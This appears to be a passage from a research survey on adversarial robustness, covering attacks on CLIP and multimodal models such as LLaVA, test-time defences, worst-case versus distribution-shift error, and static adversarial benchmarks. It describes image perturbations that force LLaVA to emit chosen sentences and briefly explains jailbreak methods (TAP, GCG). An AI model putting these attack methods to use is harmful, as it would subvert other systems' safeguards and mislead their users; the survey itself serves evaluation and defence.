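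Larger versions of CLIP are also vulnerable. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, two larger models from the open-source project OpenCLIP. The models scored 77.2% and 77.8% on ImageNet without an attack, and both scored 0.0% under attack at 2/255. Fine-tuning with FARE raised their scores under attack to 48.4% and 41.8%. The larger model, ViT-g/14, did worse, perhaps because it trained on smaller batches.

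Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked the text encoder, by changing a single character in news items that CLIP had to sort by topic. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 44.7% for ViT-L/14. Replacing its image encoder with a hardened one left accuracy under attack almost unchanged, at 44.5%, so robustness to image attacks did not carry over to text attacks. Adversarial training of the text encoder raised accuracy under attack to 60.1%.

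### When the verdict depends on the attack

In all the attacks on images so far, the attacker has the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues also tried weaker attackers, and compared CLIP with ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same types of network. The attacks used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet ViT-B/32 | CLIP ResNet-101 | ImageNet ResNet-101 |
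|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 78.7% | 62.3% | 76.2% |
| Images built against another model | 61.1% | 76.5% | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| Queries only | 41.0% | 72.0% | 36.2% | 57.5% |
| One gradient step | 10.2% | 22.0% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second row shows a transfer attack, in which the attacker computed the altered images on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and then gave them to the other models. CLIP ViT-B/32 lost only about two points, which on its own could make it look robust. CLIP's ResNet-101 also did better than the ImageNet ResNet-101, despite its lower starting accuracy. But the ImageNet ResNet-101 has a similar design to the attacker's model and was trained on the same images. CLIP probably did better because it was less similar to the attacker's model, which would not help against an attacker who used CLIP itself.

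The order reverses in the third row, where the attacker cannot see the parameters but can send the model many slightly different copies of a picture and estimate the gradient from its outputs. CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 22 points and the ImageNet version lost about 7. CLIP is clearly weaker against this attack, which is a realistic threat to a model behind a web service.

Under repeated gradient steps, all four models have accuracy at or near zero. The ImageNet ViT's two points don't make it usefully robust, and the two ResNets are level only because accuracy can't go below zero. Separating models this fragile requires using smaller budgets or measuring how much each image must change to fool the model. Wang and colleagues also measured this change with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change. The median was about 0.2 brightness levels for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 1.2 for the ImageNet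 version. Part of this difference may come from images that CLIP already gets wrong without an attack.

A weak attack can also make larger models appear more robust. Wang and colleagues tested four CLIP ResNets, from ResNet-50 to the much larger ResNet50x16. In order of size, their accuracies were 5.9%, 8.6%, 12.2% and 14.6% after an attack of one gradient step, but all four scored 0% when the attack took repeated steps.

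Automatically searching for better captions made little difference to any of these results. This is unsurprising because the attacker targets the image encoder and can adjust the attack to the user's captions.

### Text written on the picture

An attacker can also fool CLIP without computing anything, by writing the name of a different object on the picture. Wang and colleagues tested this typographic attack on ImageNet by picking a wrong class at random for each picture and printing that class's name on it in eight places.

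CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 59.9% to 22.6%, and it predicted the printed class for 40.4% of the pictures. The ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.7%, and it predicted the printed class for only 0.03%. The letters cover part of the picture, which would explain the ImageNet model's smaller drop, but only CLIP responded to what they spelled.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny. The ImageNet ResNet-50 also did badly there, with 13.9% accuracy. Accuracy alone would have made its failure look similar to CLIP's, but it predicted the printed class only 8.2% of the time, about what one would expect if its errors were spread over the nine wrong classes. CLIP ResNet-50 predicted the printed class 99.4% of the time.

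CLIP has this weakness because it learned to read. Web pictures often contain words that also appear in their captions, so reading helps a model match the two. An ImageNet classifier gains little from reading. The largest version of CLIP tested, ResNet50x16, answered with the printed class most often on ImageNet (50.2%). The two vision transformers did so much less often (13.1% and 25.1%), so network design matters too.

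The perturbation budget does not apply to this attack because the words are plainly visible. Wang and colleagues placed the text at random and did not search for the most damaging word or position. Their figures therefore measure CLIP's response to one fixed kind of alteration, and an attacker who did search could presumably do more damage.

### Language models that use CLIP

Many multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP's image encoder to process the pictures. One is LLaVA, an open model that connects the encoder to a language model called Vicuna. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output each of six sentences they had chosen, including advice to sell one's stocks. For each sentence, they altered 25 pictures by at most 2/255, and LLaVA produced the exact sentence all 150 times.

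These attacks used 10,000 steps. With 500 steps they succeeded much less often, so a tester who stopped there could have reported that LLaVA was fairly safe. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the image encoder with one fine-tuned by FARE, without retraining the language model, none of the 150 attacks at 2/255 succeeded.

Transfer attacks are also much more dangerous when models share an encoder. OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA with a different language model. Schlarmann and colleagues altered pictures by up to 4/255 to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave the same pictures to LLaVA. LLaVA's score on a standard measure of caption quality fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Anyone can download CLIP, so a company that builds on it gains little by keeping the rest of its system secret.

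*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) used a larger budget of 8/255 and a stronger series of attacks. LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder averaged 54.6% on four sets of questions about pictures. A single 100-step attack reduced this to 12.5%, and the full series reduced it to 0%. With a FARE encoder, LLaVA still averaged 14.2%.

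The best results came from encoders trained adversarially from the start on web-scale collections of captioned pictures. One of these, with the same network design as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, had an accuracy of 25.9% under the full series of attacks and 51.9% on unaltered pictures, less than three points below ordinary CLIP. So adversarial training doesn't have to cause the heavy loss of ordinary accuracy seen after a short fine-tuning. Web-scale data did help here, but it was used for adversarial training.

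Malik and colleagues also adversarially trained LLaVA as a whole with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 36.5%, and accuracy under the full series of attacks stayed at zero. When they applied the same procedure to LLaVA with the robust encoder, accuracy under attack rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. The language model apparently can't make up for an encoder whose output an attacker controls.

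### Defences added at test time

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for large models, so several groups have tried to protect CLIP without changing its parameters. Their results are hard to interpret unless the attacker in the tests knows about the defence.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) observe in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that a little random noise moves the embeddings of images altered by PGD less than those of clean images. Their defence adds noise to each incoming image and checks how far the embedding moves. If it moves by less than 20% of its length, the defence alters the image again, by up to 4/255, to push the embedding as far as possible from where it was.

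Against changes of 1/255, this defence raised average accuracy on 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2%, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than two points. Against changes of 4/255, average accuracy with the defence was 20.6%. In both tests the attacker knew all of CLIP's parameters but didn't know about the defence. Xing and colleagues also describe an adaptive attack, in which the attacker includes an approximation of the defence in the search. They acknowledge that this attack may break the defence, but don't report accuracy under it. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) develops the defence further. The "adaptive" in its subtitle refers to the defence, not to the attack.

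Su and Balogh's ATAC method compares a picture's embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences point in roughly the same direction, it treats the picture as altered and shifts the embedding along that direction. CLIP with this defence averaged 80.9% accuracy on 13 datasets under ordinary PGD at 4/255, but only about 60% on the unaltered pictures.

The first figure can't be a robust accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so worst-case accuracy never exceeds accuracy on clean images. The most striking case is Country211, where CLIP has to name the country where a photograph was taken. With ATAC, it was right for 16.5% of the original photographs and 65.6% of the attacked ones. The extra information must have come from the attack, since PGD uses the correct label to compute its changes to the image. Those changes leave a trace in the embedding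 that the defence can detect.

Su and Balogh recognise that their method exploits a flaw in this type of attack. They report that ATAC still does better than other defences against attacks without the flaw, and that it keeps "nontrivial robustness" against adaptive ones, which is a much more modest claim than 80.9%.

Other recent work does test informed attackers. *PDA* (2026) defends vision-language models by randomly rewording and breaking up text. It also tests attacks on the random components, since an attack prepared for only one random version may be poorly matched to the defence. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to the picture brought ordinary LLaVA close to the level of the robust models. The gain survived an attack that averaged over many samples of noise, but did not extend to attackers with full knowledge of the defence, so they recommend adding noise only where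 the attacker lacks that knowledge.

A good test-time defence may still be possible. But the large gains so far come from tests in which the attacker did not adapt to the defence, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who did.

### Newer encoders

Many current systems use encoders other than CLIP, and there is less evidence about these. One of these, SigLIP, learns from captioned pictures as CLIP does, but with a different training objective. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) compares it with ordinary and adversarially trained CLIP encoders, using its own score instead of robust accuracy. SigLIP scored between 0.08 and 0.35, similar to ordinary CLIP, while encoders from four kinds of adversarial training scored between 3.3 and 5.0 at the larger of two budgets. The models differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

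OpenVLA, a model that controls robots, combines SigLIP with DINOv2, a later version of DINO. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites an earlier result in which PGD reduced OpenVLA's success rate on simulated tasks from over 95% to under 5%. The attack's budget was 16/255, eight times the budget that defeats CLIP, so the result is weak evidence of how OpenVLA would fare against invisible changes.

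*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) also offers some evidence in favour of DINOv2, from attacks on detectors of AI-generated images. The detectors held up well when the attacker targeted only the encoder's output, which the paper attributes to the stability of DINOv2's features. They lost much of this resilience when the attacker trained a simple classifier on top of the encoder and attacked the two together. The first attack had evidently been changing the wrong features, so its failure was poor evidence of robustness.

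Published tests that give the attacker full access to the parameters are hard to find for SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, the latest versions of these encoders. Such attacks reduced the scores of CLIP, OpenCLIP's larger models and the original DINO to about zero. Ordinary training probably hasn't made their successors robust, but this is a guess until someone tests them.

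## How average-case and worst-case error are related

CLIP's accuracy on drawings and its accuracy under attack are both averages over many pictures. Writing both in the same notation shows when we can infer something about one from a result on the other.

### One notation for both measures

Let P be the distribution of standard test pictures with their labels, and let Q be any other distribution of labelled pictures, such as sketches. E stands for an average over random draws. The average-case error of a classifier f under Q is

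A(f, Q) = E { 1[f(x) ≠ y] }, with (x, y) drawn from Q

The term 1[f(x) ≠ y] now counts wrong answers instead of right ones. The worst-case error at a budget of ε is

W(f, ε) = E { max 1[f(z) ≠ y] over all z within ε of x }, with (x, y) drawn from P

This is one minus the robust accuracy defined earlier, for the whole distribution instead of n test images.

Suppose a test has four pictures. Brightening them all by one level makes f misclassify only the first, and darkening them all by one level makes it misclassify only the second. f classifies the other two correctly under both changes, but for each there is a more intricate pattern of one-level changes that makes f misclassify it. The average-case error is 25% under brightening and 25% under darkening. The worst-case error is 100%, because the attacker can choose a different change for each picture.

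The attacker's four altered pictures are also a distribution, though nobody could have written it down without examining f. This is true in general:

W(f, ε) = max { A(f, Q) : Q within ε of P }

Here "Q within ε of P" means that one can turn P into Q by changing each colour value in each picture by at most ε and keeping the picture's label. In technical terms, the ∞-Wasserstein distance between P and Q is at most ε. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, explain this as moving all the probability from one distribution to the other without moving any of it further than ε.

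*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a short proof. Replace every picture in P with its most damaging permitted variant. The result is a distribution within ε of P whose average error is W(f, ε), so the maximum is at least that large. Now take any other Q within ε of P. Each of its pictures is a permitted variant of some original, so it can't do more damage than the worst variant of that original. The maximum is therefore no larger than W(f, ε) either. (Pydi and Jog show that the worst-case error can be undefined for some classifiers on continuous inputs. Digital pictures avoid this problem because they have finitely many possible values.)

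An attack is therefore a distribution shift. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) describes adversarial training as a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which means training a model for the worst distribution in a given set. But the worst distribution depends on the model f, so retraining the model changes the attacker's Q but not ImageNet-C.

### Which results carry over

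The error under any fixed shift within ε of P is a lower bound on the worst-case error W. If the error rate is 25% after brightening by one level, then W is at least 25% at that budget and could be as high as 100%.

In the other direction, a low worst-case error guarantees a low error under every shift within ε. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses this guarantee. Suppose someone has secretly altered each picture in a training set by at most ε. The original pictures are then within ε of the altered ones, so the worst-case error on the altered data is an upper bound on the ordinary error on the original data. Adversarial training on the altered pictures lowers that bound.

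Neither result applies to sketches. A sketch of a dog differs from any photograph of a dog by far more than two brightness levels in most of its pixels, so the distribution of sketches is not within ε of P. The error on sketches can be higher or lower than the worst-case error on photographs.

Raising ε enough to include the sketches doesn't help, because an attacker allowed to make changes that large could also turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. Pydi and Jog note that the worst-case error can reach zero only if pictures with different labels are at least 2ε apart.

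Another approach limits the average change instead of the largest one, so a few pictures may change a lot if most change little. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* shows that the average limit allows every shift the stricter limit allows, and others, so the worst error is at least as large. It can be infinite. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes some limits of this type because the squared error of a prediction grows faster than the measure of how far the data move.

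Drawing pictures from a shifted Q and then attacking each one combines the two measures, as in the attack on ImageNet-R in the opening comparison. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination to explain why adversarially trained language models still fail. Such a model may refuse a harmful request with a carefully optimised attack string, then comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it. Hu and colleagues distinguish error caused by an imperfect search for the worst change near each training example from error caused by a training set that covers too few kinds of request. Adversarial training has mostly addressed the search. They generated new requests with a text generator, trained on attacked versions of them, and obtained considerably more robust models.

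### Random noise against a deliberate attack

A linear classifier shows how far apart the average and the worst case can be, even when both allow changes of the same size. Let the classifier compute a score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and answer "dog" if the score is positive. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 colour values. Suppose all the weights have the same size a, some positive and some negative.

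Random noise that raises or lowers each value by ε changes the score by a sum of d terms, each either +εa or −εa. Most of these terms cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is εa√d. An attacker instead chooses each sign to lower the score, so no terms cancel and the score falls by εad, which is √d ≈ 388 times the standard deviation under random noise.

Equal weights give the largest possible ratio. For other weights, the attacker's change is ε times the sum of their absolute values. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio is still about 310, but a classifier that uses only one colour value has a ratio of 1.

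If a picture's score is ten standard deviations above zero, the probability that random signs change the answer is below e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sums of independent terms). The attacker needs only 10/388 of the budget, about 2.6%. With a budget of 8/255, that is 0.2 brightness levels per value. Digital pictures only have whole levels, but changing about a fifth of the values by one level has the same effect.

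A much more likely failure can be found without this kind of attack. If random noise causes an error with probability 10⁻⁴, then 10,000 independent tries produce at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000, or about 63%. A persistent person who knows nothing about the model can find this failure, and so can a patient tester. If the probability is instead 2 × 10⁻²², a billion tries per second for a year would have less than one chance in 100,000 of finding the failure, but someone who knows the weights finds it at once.

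Testing with random noise can't distinguish a margin of 10 standard deviations from a margin of 400. A classifier with either margin makes no errors in any feasible number of tries, but an attacker with the full budget defeats only the one with the smaller margin.

### Resistant to attack and wrong about the birds

The reverse failure is just as easy to construct. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Suppose a classifier uses only the average blue value of the background, which is 160 for water and 80 for land, and predicts "water bird" when that average is above 120.

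An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the average by at most eight levels, which is never enough to cross the threshold. If 95% of the standard test pictures have the expected background, the classifier scores 95% with or without the attack. It scores 50% on a test where half the birds have the unexpected background, and 0% on ducks standing in fields.

This classifier is also linear with equal weights, and an attacker can still move its score more than a hundred times as far as random noise typically does. The attack fails because the classifier's margin of 40 levels is five times the attacker's budget. High dimension makes an attack much stronger than noise, but its success also depends on the margin.

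### The best case for a link

These examples show that a model can have one kind of robustness without the other, but they don't show that this happens in real networks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that at least one average-case measure is closely linked to a model's vulnerability to attack. They add Gaussian noise to images, changing each colour value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and record the share μ of noisy copies that a model misclassifies.

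For a linear model, these two numbers determine the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error:

distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. Distance here means the straight-line length of the whole change, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

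Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect, given how often these models misclassify noisy images.

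Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem that needs no assumption about the model. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, then at least half the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. But this bounds the distance to an error from the noisy images, not from the clean one. For the clean image, they rely on the errors lying roughly on the far side of a flat boundary.

Even where the formula holds, progress in noise translates into very little protection:

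| Errors in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

On a 224-by-224 image, an attacker who changes every value by 2/255 moves the image a distance of about 3.0. For the classifier with equal weights to resist that attack, its error rate in this noise would have to be below 10⁻²⁰⁰. No noise benchmark can measure an error rate that low, so a model could improve on the benchmark year after year and still have zero accuracy under attack.

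The link also has exceptions. An adversarially trained model for handwritten digits resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise, because its decision boundary was not close to flat. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved average accuracy over a range of corruptions but lowered it on fog and contrast. Under the most severe change of contrast, the ordinary model was 85% accurate and the adversarially trained model was 55% accurate.

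In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built a visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes and could approximate training on unlimited data. Ordinary test errors were mostly near that boundary, on pictures that are hard for people too, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, including on obvious cases. Training with Gaussian noise removed about 90% of the adversarial errors. This supports a connection between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks, but it also means that ordinary test accuracy can be a poor guide to either.

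The noise argument is most useful for identifying doubtful defences. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that later attacks had broken, and found that none had improved accuracy in noise. A defence that is said to resist small attacks but doesn't improve accuracy in noise is suspect. Even if it does improve accuracy in noise, it still needs to be tested against attacks.

### Attacks and natural shifts across many models

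Gaussian noise is a synthetic shift, but the claims about CLIP concern natural shifts. Taori and colleagues compared the accuracy drop of each ImageNet model in their collection under four PGD attacks with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected much as ImageNet's were. The correlation was −0.05, which means the two had almost no linear relationship.

They also calculated effective robustness on the attacks themselves, which changes the ImageNetV2 figure slightly, and repeated the comparison for other natural shifts. The correlations leave out the standard models used to fit the baseline.

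| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to attacks | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.70 | 0.52 |

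The low figure for ImageNetV2 is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost every model's effective robustness there was between −1.4 and 2.1 points, which leaves little variation to explain. Still, individual models can easily rank differently on the two kinds of robustness. A large network trained on Instagram pictures had higher effective robustness than an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (1.26 points versus −0.03) but lower average accuracy under the four attacks (24% versus 57%).

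The high correlations at the bottom of the table make sense because those two tests pick the worst of several nearly identical video frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had the 6.7 points of effective robustness mentioned earlier, despite their lower plain accuracy. Taori and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on YTBB-Robust, where effective robustness averaged 4.9 points and adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frame than an ordinary ResNet-50.

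ImageNet-R provides the best evidence that training against attacks can help with a large natural shift. On this dataset, one network trained on PGD attacks, with extra layers that filter noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than the original network. But the overall correlation on ImageNet-R was only 0.30, so this network is not typical.

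Even a high correlation would not show that one kind of robustness causes the other. Robustness to changes in brightness was among the best predictors of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on that dataset. Another model, trained on altered colour saturation, lost only 1 point when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. But it lost 18 points between video frames, almost as many as the ordinary model, which lost 19.

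### Measures between the average and the worst case

The video tests measure worst-of-k error, which counts a picture as wrong if the model fails on any of k variants. With one random variant, this is average-case error. As k grows, it approaches worst-case error, but with random variants it can approach extremely slowly. If the model fails on each variant independently with probability 1%, it fails on at least one of 20 variants 18% of the time. In the linear example, the model would almost certainly be right on all of a billion random variants.

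Worst-group error is the highest average error among groups of test pictures. For the bird classifier, the groups could be the four combinations of bird and background, and the worst-group error would be 100%. This reveals the classifier's reliance on background, which an attack at 8/255 misses. But someone has to think of the groups beforehand, and the error within each group is still an average, so a model with a low worst-group error may still fail completely under attack.

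In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose a measure that ignores rare failures. They count an image as correct if the model correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − t of its random variants, where t is a chosen tolerance. At t = 0.01, up to 1% of the variants may fail. They train the model on random variants of each image, concentrating on those with the highest loss.

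The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. Both the random changes and the attack were limited to 8/255.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Random changes, average | At least 99% of random changes | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| With random changes | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
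| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

The probabilistically robust model is the best of the four against random changes and the worst against an attack of the same size. For 88.6% of pictures, it classifies at least 99 in 100 randomly changed versions correctly, but its accuracy under a PGD attack is below 1%. On the MNIST digits, the same method raised accuracy under attack from about 0% to 26%, compared with 94% for adversarial training.

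Robey and colleagues also explain mathematically why a model can be made robust to all but rare perturbations with little loss of ordinary accuracy. They consider two classes whose inputs form bell-shaped clusters. For any tolerance above zero, the extra error from requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, but at a tolerance of exactly zero it doesn't shrink. As in the linear example, this is because almost all random changes in high dimensions have little effect on the score, while a few have a large one.

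Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on who supplies the inputs. If a model fails on 1% of the random variants of a picture, noise from a camera sensor will cause a failure about 1% of the time. An attacker who can submit 100 random variants has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure, even without access to the model's gradients.

Robey's (2024) thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, covers robustness to perturbations and robustness to distribution shift in separate parts, and both parts include methods of this intermediate kind. For distribution shift, the variation is between whole distributions, such as pictures from different sources, rather than between variants of one picture.

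### When training against attacks helps under shift

Theoretical work by Moayeri and colleagues (2022) found a trade-off in which adversarial training makes a model rely more on misleading cues such as backgrounds. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that adversarial training can either increase or reduce this reliance, even in a very simple model.

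Wang, Pan and Wang use data with two features: a core feature that always matches the label, like the shape of a bird in a photo, and a spurious feature that matches it only some of the time, like the photo's background. Each feature forms two bell-shaped clusters and is easier to use when the clusters are further apart relative to their spread. They calculate the best linear classifier for the training data, move every training example slightly in the direction that hurts this classifier most, and calculate the best classifier for the altered data. They then compare the two classifiers on a balanced test, where the spurious feature does not predict the label.

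The outcome can depend on which feature differs more between the classes. Suppose the core feature averages +3 for one class and −3 for the other, while the spurious feature averages +1 and −1 when it matches the label. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 1 can move the core averages to +2 and −2 and the matching spurious averages to 0. The core feature still separates the classes and the spurious one mostly doesn't, so the new classifier relies on the core feature. If the averages are swapped, the attack moves the core averages to 0 instead, and the new classifier relies on the spurious feature.

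The full calculation is consistent with this. Training on altered data reduced accuracy on the balanced test when the spurious feature was easier to use than the core feature and strongly tied to the label. Accuracy could rise when the core feature was easier to use, even if the spurious feature was strongly tied to the label. It could also rise for a wide range of features if that tie was only moderate. These gains occurred when the budget limited the change to each feature separately, as ε does for pixels. Limiting the total length of the change did not consistently improve accuracy.

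The result applies to linear classifiers, and Wang, Pan and Wang checked it only on artificial data with two features. It may help explain why the PGD-trained network gained 5.7 points on ImageNet-R while CLIP lost nearly eight after adversarial training. Testing that explanation would require measuring how easily each network can use the core and spurious features in real photographs, which Wang, Pan and Wang say is still difficult.

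## Fixed test sets that are called adversarial

Some test sets with "adversarial" in their names or descriptions are fixed collections of inputs that their makers found by searching for failures of earlier models. Nobody repeats the search for each new model tested, so a new model's score on such a static adversarial benchmark is often closer to a measure of its general accuracy than of its resistance to attack.

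### How ImageNet-A came about

The best-known example for images is ImageNet-A, on which CLIP did so much better than a ResNet-101. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) made it by adversarial filtering, which means collecting many candidate inputs and using a model's mistakes to decide which to keep. They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the nature website iNaturalist and other sites, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 photographs of each confusion, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, and chose clear pictures of a single class by hand.

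For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925 of these, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the final selection by hand left 80. The full set has 7,500 photographs. They estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly, whereas the accuracy of a ResNet-50 they trained from scratch was 2.17%.

ImageNet-A resembles the result of an attack on the two networks used to filter it, because someone searched a huge number of pictures for ones those networks got wrong. For every other model, it is a natural distribution shift made up of difficult photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish their photographs from images with small computed changes, but a reader who knows only the paper's title could easily miss the difference.

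A model's score on ImageNet-A does not show whether it can resist an attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, slightly less than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. CLIP scores far higher than either, but still fails completely under attack.

### Why scores on a filtered set rise so fast

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right, and someone keeps only the 100 it gets wrong. The classifier scores 0% on those by construction, and so does a weaker one that misses the same 100 and 50 others. A stronger classifier whose only errors are 90 of those 100 scores 10%, and one whose only errors are 50 of them scores 50%. For these stronger classifiers, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original photographs adds ten points on the filtered set.

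Taori and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. For more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. In the dragonfly example, selecting the photographs the networks got wrong left 11% of them. If other models' mistakes overlapped as neatly as in the invented example, each point on ImageNet would come with about nine on ImageNet-A. This agrees only roughly with the measured rate, because real models' mistakes overlap less neatly and the photographs went through further rounds of selection.

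Ordinary improvements to classifiers were enough to raise scores on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues report 6.1% for the deeper ResNet-152, 11.4% for a ResNet-50 pretrained on about ten times as many labelled images, and 28.2% for a vision transformer. The set did reveal a weakness these models share, since photographs chosen to defeat ResNet-50 were hard for every network they tried. Training a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve its accuracy on the other 20%, so the difficulty was not a single quirk that a model could easily learn to handle.

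Adversarially filtered tests for language models can become easy just as quickly. Taori and colleagues cite SWAG, a test of commonsense inference. When SWAG appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT, a new language model, scored 86%.

### ANLI and AdvGLUE

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes two later language tests that also targeted particular models, ANLI and AdvGLUE. ANLI tests natural language inference, or judging whether one statement follows from another. Its examples come from several rounds in which people looked for ones that fooled the strongest models of the time, such as BERT-Large and RoBERTa. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, a general test of language understanding, and alters them with typos, replaced words, paraphrases and unrelated sentences, optimised against BERT and RoBERTa.

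AdvGLUE is closer to an attack than ImageNet-A is, because it consists of altered versions of existing questions. If a threat model allows those alterations, any error they cause in a new model counts towards that model's worst-case error. A correct answer is much weaker evidence, because it only shows that the new model withstood a change designed for BERT or RoBERTa. Testing a new model on AdvGLUE is a transfer attack, like the use of pictures built against a ResNet-152 that barely affected one version of CLIP.

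### Correlations with general capability

Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on these and other safety benchmarks follow a model's general ability. They began with 12 ability tests, including MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). They put the results in a matrix B with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the set of weights for which the weighted sum of the test results varies most between models. The capabilities score of model i is

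cᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. The scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model. For vision models, Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy.

The capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between these scores and the results on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. It compares only the order of the models, so it is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low.

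| Test | Model its inputs were chosen or built against | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Leading models of the time, such as BERT-Large | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | BERT and RoBERTa | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna | 45.8% |
| Gradient attack (PGD) on ImageNet, 8/255 | The model under test | −41.8% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Other language models | −42.8% |
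| Human-written jailbreaks | No single model | −31.4% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Other language models | −28.4% |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model comply with a request it should refuse. TAP uses one language model to write and refine such prompts, and GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters to add to a request.

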